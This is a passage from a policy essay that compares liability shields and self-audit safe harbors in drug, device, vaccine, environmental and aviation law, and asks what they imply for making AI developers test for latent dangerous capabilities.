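The nuclear evidence calls for some caution because it reports what professionals think courts and insurers will do. Nuclear operators must also already keep detailed records, so they can't easily choose not to know about problems, and American law caps their liability. The argument is strongest for a developer that tests, fixes what it finds and records both. In the table above, a record that completely protected such a developer would reduce its expected cost from $5.5 million to $3.5 million. It would not help a developer that recorded a danger and did nothing. Some companies seem willing to accept the legal risk. Anthropic, for example, published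 its own incident reports in 2026.

Courts can also reduce the advantage of not knowing. Even if the developer had a duty to test, the hospital has to prove what the missing test would have shown, but courts sometimes relax this burden when the defendant is to blame for the missing evidence. Wagner describes a 1988 Missouri case, *Elam v. Alcolac*, in which neighbors blamed a chemical plant for their illnesses. The plant had repeatedly released toxic substances without recording them, so nobody could show which substances each neighbor had breathed. The court ruled for the neighbors because the proof the company demanded was "made impossible by the very conduct of the defendant."

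Critics said the court had abandoned rational analysis, and the Missouri company's behavior was unusually bad, since it had ignored monitoring rules and broken an agreement to install monitors. A developer that skipped an optional test would look much less blameworthy, but one that skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework would be closer to the Missouri company. A court might then be more willing to let a jury assume that the test would have found the danger.

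Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole, to avoid having to prove injury. A court could then order a company to test before anyone was hurt. For an AI model, the court would have to decide which tests to order and how hard the testers had to try. The results could still become evidence against the developer, but the developer could no longer avoid producing them by choosing not to test.

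## What happened when drug, device and vaccine makers were shielded

Since the 1980s, American courts and legislatures have protected some makers of medical products from most lawsuits while leaving makers of very similar products exposed. If safe harbors discourage search, there should be some sign that the protected companies kept running the tests their regulators required but cut back on others.

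A hidden side effect is also a reasonable analogy for a latent capability, because the product has it from the start, testing before sale can miss it, and the maker is usually in the best position to look for it.

### Devices after *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of 8, and the label advised against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, claiming among other things that it had been negligent in designing and testing the catheter.

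The plaintiffs lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the court held, eight to one, that state tort law imposes such requirements. The ruling covers claims of negligent testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. A protected maker therefore has no general duty under state law to test more than federal rules require.

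The protection applies only to devices with premarket approval, the strictest form of review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must submit full reports of every safety study it knows about or reasonably should know about, and the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Most devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005 the FDA authorized 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

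After approval, protected makers must also tell the FDA about new studies they know of or should know of, and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The FDA can withdraw its approval. The ruling left open whether patients could still sue a maker for breaking the federal rules, and some later courts have allowed such claims.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after the ruling, approvals in high-risk device categories rose relative to approvals in low-risk ones. That is expected if makers care about liability, because immunity is worth more to the maker of a risky device. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which fits the idea that the ruling moved some liability from makers to doctors.

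This comparison controls for trends that affected both categories equally, but not for a technical advance or a change in FDA practice that affected only risky devices. It also measures what companies brought to market, not how hard they looked for hidden faults. Each approval needed its own evidence, so companies may have done more testing in total after the ruling but tested each device less than they would have under the threat of lawsuits.

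Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted 215,483 cases against 16 of them, in 37 groups of federal lawsuits. After the 2008 ruling, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had taken the easier regulatory route. So the ruling reduced what protected makers could expect to pay.

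It is harder to tell whether lower liability then reduced search. Galasso and Luo found that a firm defending a mass lawsuit over one type of device became more likely to file safety patents in that area, and that safety patents made up a larger share of its patents there. Both measures returned to their old levels when the litigation ended. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during or after the litigation.

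This suggests that lawsuits put some pressure on firms to work on safety. But a firm facing thousands of claims already knows what people say went wrong, so its safety patents are probably attempts to fix a known danger rather than search for unknown ones. The measures are also rough, because the researchers identified safety patents by words such as "reliable" and "error," and had no data on how many patients used each device.

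Their findings on injury reports raise a different possibility, that a company may be less reluctant to report injuries if patients can't sue it. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device submit many of their reports as quarterly summaries, which it didn't publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Lawsuits were more common where there were more public reports, but not where there were more unpublished ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for possible cases, so filing a public report can expose a company to lawsuits.

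Galasso and Luo do not settle whether publicity discourages companies from reporting. They found no sign that companies used the summaries to hide serious injuries. Companies with more serious events filed fewer hidden reports, partly because the FDA's rules excluded deaths and some serious injuries from the program.

### Devices that lost their protection

If a shield weakens the incentive to make products safe, removing it should strengthen that incentive. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied device types that the FDA moved from its middle regulatory class to its lowest. Makers of ventilator tubing, for example, no longer needed clearance before selling it. They also lost what Rogers calls a "regulatory-compliance safe harbor," because they could no longer cite FDA clearance in their defense.

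Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that were not reclassified at the time. Annual hospitalizations linked to the reclassified devices fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to what he would have expected otherwise. Deaths may have fallen too, but they had averaged only 0.2 a year per device type. The chance that a device type had a patent emphasizing safety in a given year roughly doubled.

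The improvement was concentrated in large firms, as expected if many small ones have too little money to pay damages. Rogers also looked at a group of devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015, whose makers had no legal protection to lose. The safety of these devices did not change.

The 2015 comparison is the best evidence that liability caused the improvement, because deregulation changed several things at once. For instance, deregulation brought 72 percent more new firms into the market, and competition can also affect safety. The analysis is also limited because Rogers could adjust for how often doctors used the devices in only 15 of the device types.

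How much protection the makers had to lose is also debatable. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that clearance through the easier route did not block the lawsuits in that case, though Rogers says many devices cleared this way had substantial protection in the 1990s.

Rogers also studied devices that moved from the strictest class to the middle one. By his account, their makers kept their defense. Serious events did not change consistently after the move, and hospitalizations may have risen. Fiedler, discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, called these results mixed and somewhat noisy.

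Rogers's findings are the strongest sign in this literature that a compliance defense can make products less safe, but they don't isolate the defense's effect on search. A maker that lost its defense could have reduced injuries by looking for unknown faults or by fixing ones it already knew about.

### Brand-name and generic makers of the same drug

Drug law produced a sharper contrast, because it gave companies that sell the same drug very different exposure.

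Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against injecting it that way. Wyeth, the brand-name maker, replied that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Levine. Federal law had not prevented Wyeth from strengthening the warning, because a brand-name maker can add a warning before the FDA approves it. The court also thought lawsuits help uncover unknown hazards, because the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

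Two years later, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned patients who developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version. By five votes to four, the court held that patients can't sue a generic maker for leaving out a warning that federal law did not allow it to add. In 2013, *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* also blocked most claims about a generic drug's design. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes generic makers as almost entirely shielded from lawsuits over their labels.

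Generic drug makers' duty to look for side effects did not change. The FDA explained in the Federal Register (2013) that both brand-name and generic makers must have written procedures for collecting, evaluating and reporting side effects. They must also review what they learn from patients, studies and the scientific literature, including unpublished papers, and keep their labels accurate. The two therefore had the same regulatory duties but very different liability. This would be a nearly ideal test of the theory if someone had measured what each spent on monitoring before and after 2011.

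The theory predicts that generic drug makers would search less for risks after *Mensing*. A maker that missed a risk no longer had to pay damages for it. A maker that found one could not change its own label and could only ask the FDA to act, as RAPS explains. Publicizing a new risk can also be very expensive. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018) estimate in *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* that safety-related label changes cost drug companies between $569 million and $882 million on average.

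The FDA expected monitoring to suffer, writing that *Mensing* "alters the incentives" for generic makers to carry out required surveillance (quoted in the National Law Review). Justice Sotomayor made the same point in her dissent, which appears in the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Comments on Labeling Changes for Generic Drugs*, though she thought a brand-name maker still selling the drug would have a reason to look. These are informed predictions, but they don't show that monitoring declined.

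Even a brand-name maker that stays in the market may have little reason to look for side effects. According to the Federal Register, when a generic version exists, pharmacists dispense it about 94 percent of the time. Suppose a $2 million study would reveal a side effect in time to prevent $20 million of harm. If the brand-name maker supplies 6 percent of patients, its customers would suffer only $1.2 million of that harm. The maker wouldn't pay for the study even if it were certain to be liable to all of them. California's highest court partly restored the incentive in 2017 by letting patients who took a generic sue the brand-name maker over the label.

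Many drugs sold as generics no longer have a brand-name maker. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a count in which 1,062 of 2,438 such drugs were sold only as generics. Zieve argued in 2014 testimony that if generic makers aren't monitoring these drugs and proposing label updates, no manufacturer is. Late warnings add to the problem. An FDA study of label changes made in 2010 found that the most critical warnings came a median of 10 to 13 years after approval, when many drugs already have generic competitors.

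In 2013 the FDA proposed to let generic drug makers add warnings on their own, as brand-name makers can. This would probably have exposed generic makers to lawsuits again. The agency put the net cost at no more than $25,852 a year. Its main estimate counted the work of submitting and reviewing label changes, but the industry was worried about liability.

The FDA gave up the plan five years later. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018) cites concerns raised in public comments and the agency's limited resources. Some commenters warned that different labels on the same drug would confuse doctors, and that the cost could drive companies out of the market and cause shortages. Others said that generic makers generally lack the data to judge a new risk. KFF Health News' *Generic Drugmakers Get Year-End Gift As FDA Backs Off Product-Liability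 Rule Proposal* quotes two FDA leaders saying that manufacturers feared "significant new burdens and liabilities."

A company that copied a drug without repeating the original trials may lack the data to investigate it well, which is a reasonable objection to relying on liability here. But generic makers receive reports of side effects from most of the patients, so a rule that leaves them little reason to study those reports wastes useful information.

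### Michigan and Vioxx

Michigan gave drug makers more protection than any other state did. Under a law that took effect in 1996, a company was not liable for a drug if the FDA had approved it and the company sold it with the approved label. The company lost this protection if it had bribed an official or intentionally withheld required information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

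Because the exception covered only companies that hid their findings, it did not apply to a maker that decided against an optional study and had no results to hide. In 2004 a federal appeals court narrowed the exception further, ruling that patients could generally use it only if the FDA had found that the company deceived the agency. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008.

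Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, shows why it matters who is allowed to investigate. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck said naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added information about the trial to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had set up that trial to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, so the decisive evidence came from a search for a new use.

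Litigation then revealed what Merck had known earlier. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had consulted for people suing Merck, used court documents to reconstruct how the company had reported deaths in two trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. An internal analysis in April 2001 counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. In July, Merck gave the FDA an analysis that omitted many deaths after patients had stopped taking the drug. It showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, a much smaller gap. Merck said that it had reported the data properly and that the deaths did not suggest the drug was to blame.

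The case shows that litigation can reveal information that a regulator lacks, even when the company has to report to that regulator. It is weaker evidence that liability makes companies search, because Merck had already run the trials and done the analysis. A cautious lawyer might conclude from the documents that companies should do fewer internal analyses.

Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims, but Michigan's law kept patients there from suing. They couldn't easily use the law's exception for withheld information, because patients usually discover such information through a lawsuit.

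Michigan repealed the protection in 2023, effective early 2024. Neither the law nor its repeal is likely to have changed how much drug companies searched for hidden dangers, because they do their research for the whole country and Michigan has only about 3 percent of the American population. Like Finland and Luxembourg, it is too small a market, so we can't infer from its experience what a national immunity would do.

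### Vaccines

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 applies nationwide. It requires families who believe that a covered vaccine injured their child to apply first to a federal fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose and pays without proof of fault. Families who reject the result can still sue, but the law presumes that the warnings were adequate if the maker followed FDA rules. It also excludes liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings.

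Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992 after a dose of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Her parents argued that her injuries were avoidable because the maker could have used a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the 1986 law blocks all claims about a vaccine's design. The majority said that Congress had left decisions about design to the FDA and other agencies. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting again, replied that no federal agency required makers to adopt safer designs as science advanced, so the ruling meant that no one would require it.

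The law did more to organize the search for side effects than the device or drug rulings did. Vaccine makers still had to run trials to get a license, and they and doctors had to report certain injuries after vaccination. The government opened a national reporting system in 1990.

Reports to that system soon revealed a danger that testing had missed. Wyeth's RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhea, went on sale in 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 given a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of the blockage in vaccinated infants. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine that month, and Wyeth withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the added risk at roughly one in 10,000 infants, too low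 for the original trials to detect reliably.

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline then tested their own rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants each, largely to check for this problem. The 1986 law gave them considerable protection from liability in the United States, but regulators and doctors were unlikely to accept another rotavirus vaccine without such evidence. So companies with a strong liability shield can still search extensively for a danger, at least when everyone already knows to look for it.

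Public agencies can neglect their part of the search. The 1986 law also required the federal health department to promote safer vaccines and report to Congress every two years. In a 2018 lawsuit over public records, the department said it could not find any such reports.

The economists Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman found that the compensation program lowered vaccine prices without affecting safety. They argue that when regulation already requires a high level of safety, liability may only add to the price. Their evidence on prices and injuries doesn't show whether makers looked less hard for unknown side effects. The 1986 law also changed how doctors reported injuries, so records from before and after are harder to compare.

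### The case for the shields

Congress passed the vaccine law in response to a crisis. According to the majority in *Bruesewitz*, patients filed only nine lawsuits over DTP between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Later research cast doubt on whether DTP had caused most of the permanent brain damage in these cases. A company in this position has little reason to search for side effects, because it has more reason to stop selling the product.

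W. Kip Viscusi and three co-authors made a broader economic case in 1994 for a defense based on compliance with FDA rules. They argued that the FDA already weighs a drug's risks and benefits carefully, while a jury sees an injured patient but not the people the drug helped. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because the public blames them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. If companies face liability on top of strict regulation, they may abandon valuable drugs or fill labels with warnings about remote risks. Their proposed defense would have covered only companies that had met the FDA's requirements, including its disclosure rules.

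Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, illustrates the concern that lawsuits can drive useful drugs off the market. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although most studies found no link. The same combination of ingredients returned to the American market thirty years later.

Viscusi's argument is strongest for risks that the FDA has considered, because a jury has little to add once the agency has weighed a known side effect and decided that the drug is still worth selling. When nobody has discovered the side effect, the jury has no expert decision to second-guess. The disclosure requirement doesn't fully solve this problem, since a company can disclose everything it knows while choosing not to learn more.

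Liability can also do damage when it falls on a company that can't investigate the product. In the early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied material for them, after the implant maker went bankrupt. In a 2022 study that compared implants with other medical devices, Galasso and Luo found that large suppliers then withdrew from the market and innovation in many kinds of permanent implant fell substantially, although DuPont's own innovation did not. The suppliers' possible liability far exceeded the profit they could expect from selling a small amount of material. Congress gave them their own protection in 1998. That shield did little to reduce the search for defects, because a company that sells plastic doesn't design or test implants.

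The same researchers' 2024 study found a narrower effect for companies that make devices themselves. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. The drop for other firms selling that type was about half as large. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

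The timing supports the concern that safety work can be used as evidence against a firm. Applications recovered only when a lawsuit ended, however long it lasted, so the delay was probably not just the time engineers needed to design something safer. People in the industry told the researchers that firms worry plaintiffs will use a redesign to show that the old product was defective. Either a liability shield or faster trials could remove that worry.

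Broader evidence on innovation gives the shields less support. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that patenting of medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' liability. Viscusi himself, in a 1993 study with Michael Moore, found that large companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research and development. That was a correlation across companies in the 1980s, so it doesn't prove that liability caused the spending. Still, Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not substantially reduce innovation in general. They treat the vaccine makers and implant suppliers as exceptions whose liability was out of proportion to what they could earn.

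These studies measured approvals, lawsuits, patents, prices, investment and injuries. None measured how much companies spent looking for unknown dangers in products they already had. The closest measure is research and development spending, but companies spend most of that money on creating products.

### What carries over to AI

The record on generic drugs suggests a problem for open-weight models. Many companies can host a model that another developer built. These hosts may serve most of its users, as generic makers supply most patients, while the original developer may serve few. If the law shields the hosts and holds the developer responsible only for its own customers, neither has a strong financial reason to look for dangers that appear after release.

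Rogers's results also depend on the age of the technology. Lighter regulation worked best for types of device that had been around for decades, by which time makers and regulators understood how they could fail. He estimates that moving a type of device from the middle regulatory class to the lowest made its reported problems more severe unless it had been on the market for about 63 years. He suggests that testing before sale is most valuable while people are still discovering how a product can fail. Advanced AI is at that stage, so his study supports keeping liability but is weak evidence for replacing required tests with liability alone.

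Reporting after release may help less with AI than with vaccines. Officials could stop RotaShield after 15 reports because its injuries appeared one at a time and doctors recognized them. A model's ability to build a computer worm might produce no reports until someone used it, and that first use could be a disaster. More of the search for dangerous capabilities therefore has to happen before release.

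The largest difference is in what the law requires of a protected company. Drug makers have to run trials before approval and report harms afterwards. Medtronic was immune only because the FDA had reviewed its catheter, and it still had to report to the agency any new study that it should have known about. This compulsory search would have continued even if the shields had ended all voluntary search. The shields are therefore closest to the safe harbor in the worked example that requires the test.

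American AI developers don't need approval to release a model, and laws such as California's SB 53 let them choose most of their own tests. If Congress gave them the immunity that device makers have, without the review that device makers must pass, they would search for dangerous capabilities only as much as they had promised in their own frameworks or had other reasons to. The fact that drug and device testing didn't obviously collapse after the shields is therefore weak evidence that a similar shield would be safe for AI.

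## Legal protection tied to looking and reporting

A legislature could protect only companies that look for hidden problems and report what they find. American environmental regulators have tried this for decades, partly because of cases like the Coors Brewing Company's. In the early 1990s, Coors paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about otherwise. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to show why companies avoid auditing themselves.

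### How fines discourage audits

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume, as Jennifer Arlen does in her work on corporate crime, that when a company looks for violations, the authorities become more likely to find them. Audits leave documents, and employees who took part may talk.

In an example with new figures, a factory has a leak that does $100,000 of harm and would cost $50,000 to fix. The regulator catches half of all leaks at firms that have audited themselves, but only a fifth at firms that haven't. It sets the fine at $200,000 so that a firm that knows about a leak faces an expected fine of $100,000, equal to the harm. A firm that hasn't audited expects to pay only $40,000. If it audited, it would find the leak and spend $50,000 on the repair, so it is better off not auditing, even if the audit is free.

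Audits also expose firms to fines for problems that aren't worth fixing. If the repair cost $150,000, society would do better to leave the leak alone. But finding the leak would raise the firm's expected fines from $40,000 to $100,000. A negligence rule doesn't punish a firm for leaving such a leak, so it removes this second problem but not the first.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more if they haven't looked. If the fine for those firms is $500,000, their expected fine is also $100,000, and an audit saves the firm as much as it saves society. But regulators seldom know how hard a firm has looked, so they propose three substitutes.

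One option is to base the fine on how the regulator caught the violation. Suppose it catches 30 percent of violations at firms that have investigated and 15 percent at other firms. It relies on an incriminating internal document in 70 percent of the first group of cases and 20 percent of the second. If the regulator charges four-thirds of the harm when it relied on such a document and eight times the harm when it didn't, both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm they cause. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation requires four-thirds.) An AI developer would then pay less when its own test report helped to prove the case, whereas such a report now tends to increase what it pays. The obvious way for firms to exploit this would be to fill their files with documents that look like the product of a serious search.

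The second substitute is disclosure. A firm that reports a violation pays a fine equal to the harm, which is much less than it would pay if caught. This works if firms report honestly, but a firm might disclose small violations to distract the regulator from a large one. A firm that never investigated might invent a moderate violation for the same purpose.

The third, "inverse negligence," adds a surcharge for any harm the firm would have prevented if it had known about the problem. It would apply to the leak that costs $50,000 to fix, but not to the one that costs $150,000. A firm that investigates would find and fix the $50,000 leak, so it would never pay the surcharge. This is nearly the reverse of the recklessness clause in Illinois's SB 3444, which would have punished developers for what they knew.

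An advantage of inverse negligence for AI is that a court wouldn't have to judge how hard the testers tried, only whether a developer that knew of the danger would have bought the safeguard. But in the model, an investigation always finds the problem. In practice, a developer that searched hard and still missed a capability would pay the surcharge too. That seems unfair, though it would give developers a reason to improve their tests.

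### What companies disclosed

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, it waives the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it promptly (now within 21 days), fixed it (normally within 60 days), and met six other conditions. A company that found the violation some other way but met the remaining conditions can get 75 percent off the punitive part. Either way, the company still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger, and violations found through monitoring that the law already required.

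Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared cases disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators found themselves. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) reports that more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping, such as failing to submit a form.

Companies weren't necessarily hiding worse violations. The policy favors disclosure of paperwork violations, because it excludes violations that cause serious harm and because a company that forgets a form saves little money and so has little to pay back. Companies may also have found and fixed larger problems without telling anyone. Still, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how much searching a policy has prompted. A similar policy for AI might bring in hundreds of reports about late documents and none about dangerous capabilities, such as writing a computer worm.

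Few companies disclosed violations. Of the about 631,000 facilities handling hazardous waste that Stafford examined, 325 disclosed a violation in 2001, or about 5 in 10,000. Regulators detected violations at about 1 in 100 facilities that year, although they inspected only 3 in 100.

Facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected the next year, a benefit the policy never promised. For a typical facility, Stafford estimates that a disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the next year from 1.87 percent to 0.04 percent. The average reduction across all facilities was about four-fifths. Stafford warns that a company could disclose a minor violation to gain an "enforcement holiday" and then commit more serious ones, though such holidays were rare because so few companies disclosed.

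In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), Toffel and Short examined whether companies behaved better after disclosing violations. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed with similar ones that hadn't, for a total of 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Those that disclosed had 21 percent fewer inspections in later years, and the odds that an inspection found nothing wrong more than doubled. About 85 percent of inspections were clean to begin with, so doubling the odds would raise that to about 92 percent.

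Inspectors might have been more lenient with companies that had disclosed violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a later version of the study, reduces this concern by looking at abnormal events that released toxic pollution. These also declined at facilities that had disclosed, but only at those that already had clean records. So the policy may have made careful companies more careful while doing little for the rest.

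Toffel and Short found inspection holidays only at facilities with good records, while Stafford found a much larger reduction in inspections at facilities with bad ones. They studied different laws and defined a good record differently, which may explain why their results differ.

The studies agree that companies are more likely to disclose violations when they expect to get caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. Stafford also found more disclosure at facilities with frequent inspections. A promise of leniency has little value to a company that nobody is likely to investigate. American AI developers face no routine government inspections, so a similar policy would likely give them less reason to disclose.

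### Privilege and immunity in the states

By 2000, 21 states had gone further than the EPA and passed laws on audit privilege, which keeps a company's audit report out of court. Some also offered immunity from penalties for violations that a company disclosed and corrected. For an AI developer, immunity would remove liability, while privilege would only keep the worm report away from the hospital's lawyers and leave the developer liable if they could prove their case without it.

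Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. With no audit policy of any kind, a typical facility had an estimated 21 percent chance of a violation in a given year. Each policy changed that figure, and the chance of an inspection, by the following number of percentage points:

| Policy | Change in chance of inspection | Change in chance of violation |
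|---|---|---|
| Federal Audit Policy | +1 | −3 |
| State audit privilege | −3 | −3 |
| State immunity | +4 | +1 |
| State self-disclosure policy | −10 | −4 |

Privilege was associated with fewer violations even though inspections also fell, which suggests that companies used audits to fix problems early. Immunity seems to have offset a little of this improvement. The federal estimate is the least certain, because most of the effects behind it were too small to distinguish from chance. Stafford also couldn't observe which companies had audited themselves, since they didn't have to tell anyone.

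In the 2007 study, immunity laws roughly doubled a typical facility's small chance of disclosing a violation, while privilege laws had no detectable effect. That makes sense, because privilege lets a company look for violations without giving it any reason to report them to the regulator.

The best evidence on how much protection to give comes from Guerrero and Innes, who studied industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They conclude that sweeping immunity weakened companies' reasons to prevent pollution. The comparison isn't conclusive, because states that pass broad immunity laws may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, but this is one of the few studies to compare strong and weak versions of the same protection.

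### The chemical-study amnesty

A 1976 law requires chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately about new information showing that a chemical presents a substantial risk. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the requirement responded to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. One of these dangers was vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

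By 1991 the agency believed that companies still had many unreported studies in their files. Companies said that the high penalties discouraged them from checking. Fines could reach $25,000 a day, so one study left unreported for a year could in theory cost a company more than $9 million.

The EPA announced a one-time amnesty in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its old files and hand over whatever it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study about effects on people and $6,000 for any other study, up to a maximum of $1 million. The program was to end on February 28, 1992. Companies with huge archives could ask for more time, but the EPA warned that it would look unfavorably on requests from any company that had sent in nothing by late November 1991.

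Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies under this program. The EPA Alumni Association counts just over 20,000 reports of substantial risk since 1977, so the program may have produced about half of them, if the two counts are comparable.

The number of studies submitted is strong evidence that companies had kept a great deal of information from the regulator and would disclose it when the price was low and predictable. It doesn't show that there were 10,000 serious dangers. A company paying $6,000 a study reached the $1 million maximum at its 167th study and could submit the rest at no further charge. Large companies therefore had good reason to include studies they weren't sure they had to report, which protected them if the agency later decided those were required.

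The companies had already run all these studies, and the amnesty only gave them a reason to look through their own records, so the number also isn't evidence that leniency makes companies search for new dangers. The amnesty may have encouraged later research by making companies less afraid to run studies, or discouraged it if they concluded that every new study would create another duty to report.

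A similar amnesty might work for AI developers, who have large stores of old test results and transcripts that nobody has examined closely. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident of 2026 in records that were months old. But an amnesty can't become routine, because a company that expects another one will wait for it.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

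The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a confidential reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, soon took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot can't use it again within five years of a violation.

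Pilots and others now file tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests that people will share bad news if someone other than the regulator receives it. The program's effect on safety is less clear. Toffel and Short noted in 2007, three decades after the program began, that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national program to measure its effectiveness.

The program also rewards people for reporting what they happened to notice, but most latent capabilities will stay hidden unless someone pays to search for them. For AI, the program is a better model for getting developers to share near misses with each other than for getting them to run a six-week test.

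### The Colorado and Texas defenses

Two states have written defenses for AI companies that find their own violations. Colorado's came first, in a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. As passed, the law gave a company a defense if it could prove that it had discovered and cured a violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The company also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

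The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, to leave time for changes. The law's defense is therefore more useful as an example of drafting than as evidence of how companies respond.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging people to commit crimes or hurt themselves. A company isn't liable if it discovers its violation through feedback, through testing (including adversarial testing), or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework.

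Unlike Colorado's version, the Texas defense doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it finds. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, so a company could find a problem, do nothing, and fix it only after being notified. The defense also fits oddly with the rest of the Texas law, because most of the prohibitions require intent, and a developer whose tests reveal an ability it never intended probably hasn't violated them.

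Neither defense does much to encourage developers to search for latent dangerous capabilities. Both apply only to enforcement by the state attorney general, so the hospital in the worm example could still sue for negligence. The maximum Texas fine for a single violation that can't be cured is $200,000, a tenth of the cost of a $2 million test, though a court could count many violations.

Both defenses also reward finding a problem rather than searching for one. If a developer finds a dangerous capability and fixes it before release, no harm follows and the developer needs no defense. If it searches carefully but misses the capability, it gets no defense under these clauses because it has discovered nothing. The protection matters mainly when a developer releases a system, finds the problem later and repairs it before anyone complains. It could therefore encourage developers to keep looking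 after release, which few other rules do.

### Protecting the people who test

Outsiders also look for dangerous capabilities, and the law can discourage them too. AI companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who checks whether a model will help build a computer worm may look like a criminal, and so lose their account or be sued.

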